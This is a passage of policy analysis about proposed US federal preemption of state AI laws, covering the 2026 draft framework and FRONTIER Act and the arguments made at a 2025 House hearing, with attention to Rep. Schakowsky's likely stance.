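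In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling "catastrophic risk", which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to protect their unreleased models from theft and hire a federally licensed auditor to check their safety work twice a year. A company that broke the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards, but state legislatures could not write tougher ones on model development while the ban lasted.

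The draft therefore differs from the 2025 moratorium in most of the ways Democrats had asked for. It is shorter and narrower, and it puts federal rules in place of the state laws it suspends.

Many supporters of regulation still disliked it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned a floor for state AI legislation into a ceiling and would stop states from addressing new harms. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal safety framework for advanced AI yet proposed but harmful on balance because its preemption was so sweeping. On the industry side, the tech trade group NetChoice supported the general effort but complained about the audits.

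Trahan answered that the threats from AI were "here and growing by the day" and that the draft set up real accountability for the most powerful systems. The case for her bargain is that most states have no safety rules for advanced models, so a federal law would protect more people even if it held back the few states that had acted. Opponents can object that AI may change a lot in three years and that Congress rarely returns to a subject quickly.

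On July 23 the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes a "uniform national standard" for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would preempt new state obligations on developers in those areas and leave consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states.

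Parts of the bill go further than the June draft. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, instead of the 15 days allowed in the draft. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

One clause of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) touches the issue Schakowsky raised about privacy. It would make licensed auditors of the very largest developers immune under federal and state law if a catastrophic risk they had assessed came to pass. Victims could sue an auditor only in federal court, for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The clause doesn't protect the developers themselves, but it would block some lawsuits against auditors that state law might otherwise allow.

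Schakowsky does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft or on the bill. She isn't one of the six sponsors listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), but neither are most House members, so her absence is weak evidence of her view. In September 2026, that entry listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees, including Energy and Commerce.

Judging by her earlier choices, the FRONTIER Act would be a close call for her. It has Democratic authors, federal duties and penalties, all of which she has wanted. But it would also set a ceiling on the audit requirement that Illinois legislators had passed almost unanimously, and she did not have to give up anything comparable for the 2022 bill.

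### The case against a patchwork

Supporters of preemption made their fullest case in front of Schakowsky at the May 2025 hearing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked members to imagine an entrepreneur with a new application who faces "hundreds of different regulatory definitions", each with its own compliance rules and risk of lawsuits. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in five months. Thierer argued that AI was interstate commerce, and so a matter for Congress, because software crosses state lines as soon as someone puts it online. He warned of a "Sacramento effect", in which American companies are squeezed between California's rules and Europe's.

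Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce said that the European Union, which critics of the industry often admire, "would never allow its member states" to regulate AI separately. He also said that differing rules hurt small companies most, because a large company can pay for compliance in every market, while a small one may have to stay out. Heather was talking about American exporters facing foreign regulations, but the same reasoning applies to differing state laws. Marc Bhargava, an investor at General Catalyst, made that argument, saying that Big Tech had "buildings full of lawyers" and would cope with state laws easily.

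If that is right, it weakens Schakowsky's description of the moratorium as a gift to Big Tech. Obernolte made this objection, saying he wanted to protect two innovators in a garage. But Microsoft and Meta had made the moratorium a top priority, which suggests that large companies also expected to gain a lot from it.

Moratorium supporters argued that the American lead over China was small and that compliance costs would shrink it. Bhargava estimated that Chinese models were 85 to 90 percent of the way to matching the best American ones. Thierer added that consumers would still have some protection under a moratorium, because laws on fraud, discrimination and unfair business practices already apply to AI. He could also cite Democrats such as Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who signed a broad AI law in 2024 and then asked Congress to preempt it.

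Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute disputed the idea that companies faced a thousand burdensome laws. She said about half of the proposed state legislation concerned deepfakes, and much of the rest would require only disclosure in areas such as health care, education and employment. (Companies also have to comply only with the bills that become law.) Kak called the state measures "the floor, not the ceiling". She described Colorado's law as requiring basic disclosures from companies and assessments showing that their products did what they claimed.

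Kak's reply on existing law was stronger. General statutes, she argued, leave people to sue after they have been harmed, which is slow and costly, and some harm can't be undone. She described an automated system that cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and another that falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. She added that small businesses buy AI as well as build it, so they too would lose protection against exaggerated claims. She said less about the cost of complying with rules that do differ between states.

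Schakowsky's support for the 2022 bill shows that she accepts the interstate commerce argument for overriding state law when the national rule is strong enough. She also complained that Congress had done almost nothing to rein in Big Tech, which is a fair reply to anyone who wants states to defer to a federal law that doesn't exist.

It doesn't address what happens before a national law passes. Congress has failed to pass a comprehensive privacy law for years, so "until then" could mean indefinitely, and a small company would have to follow differing state laws all that time. Obernolte warned at the hearing that delay also makes a national law harder to pass, because states become attached to their own rules and defend them. The 2022 bill supports his point, since it made special exceptions for Illinois and drew objections from California.

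Schakowsky has said little about China beyond her remark about pairing innovation with safety. Mullin and Trahan took up the point in May 2025, arguing that the choice between regulation and innovation was false. States can address the concern about small companies without preemption by exempting them, as California largely did in SB 53. Schakowsky has not made that argument in her statements on these bills.
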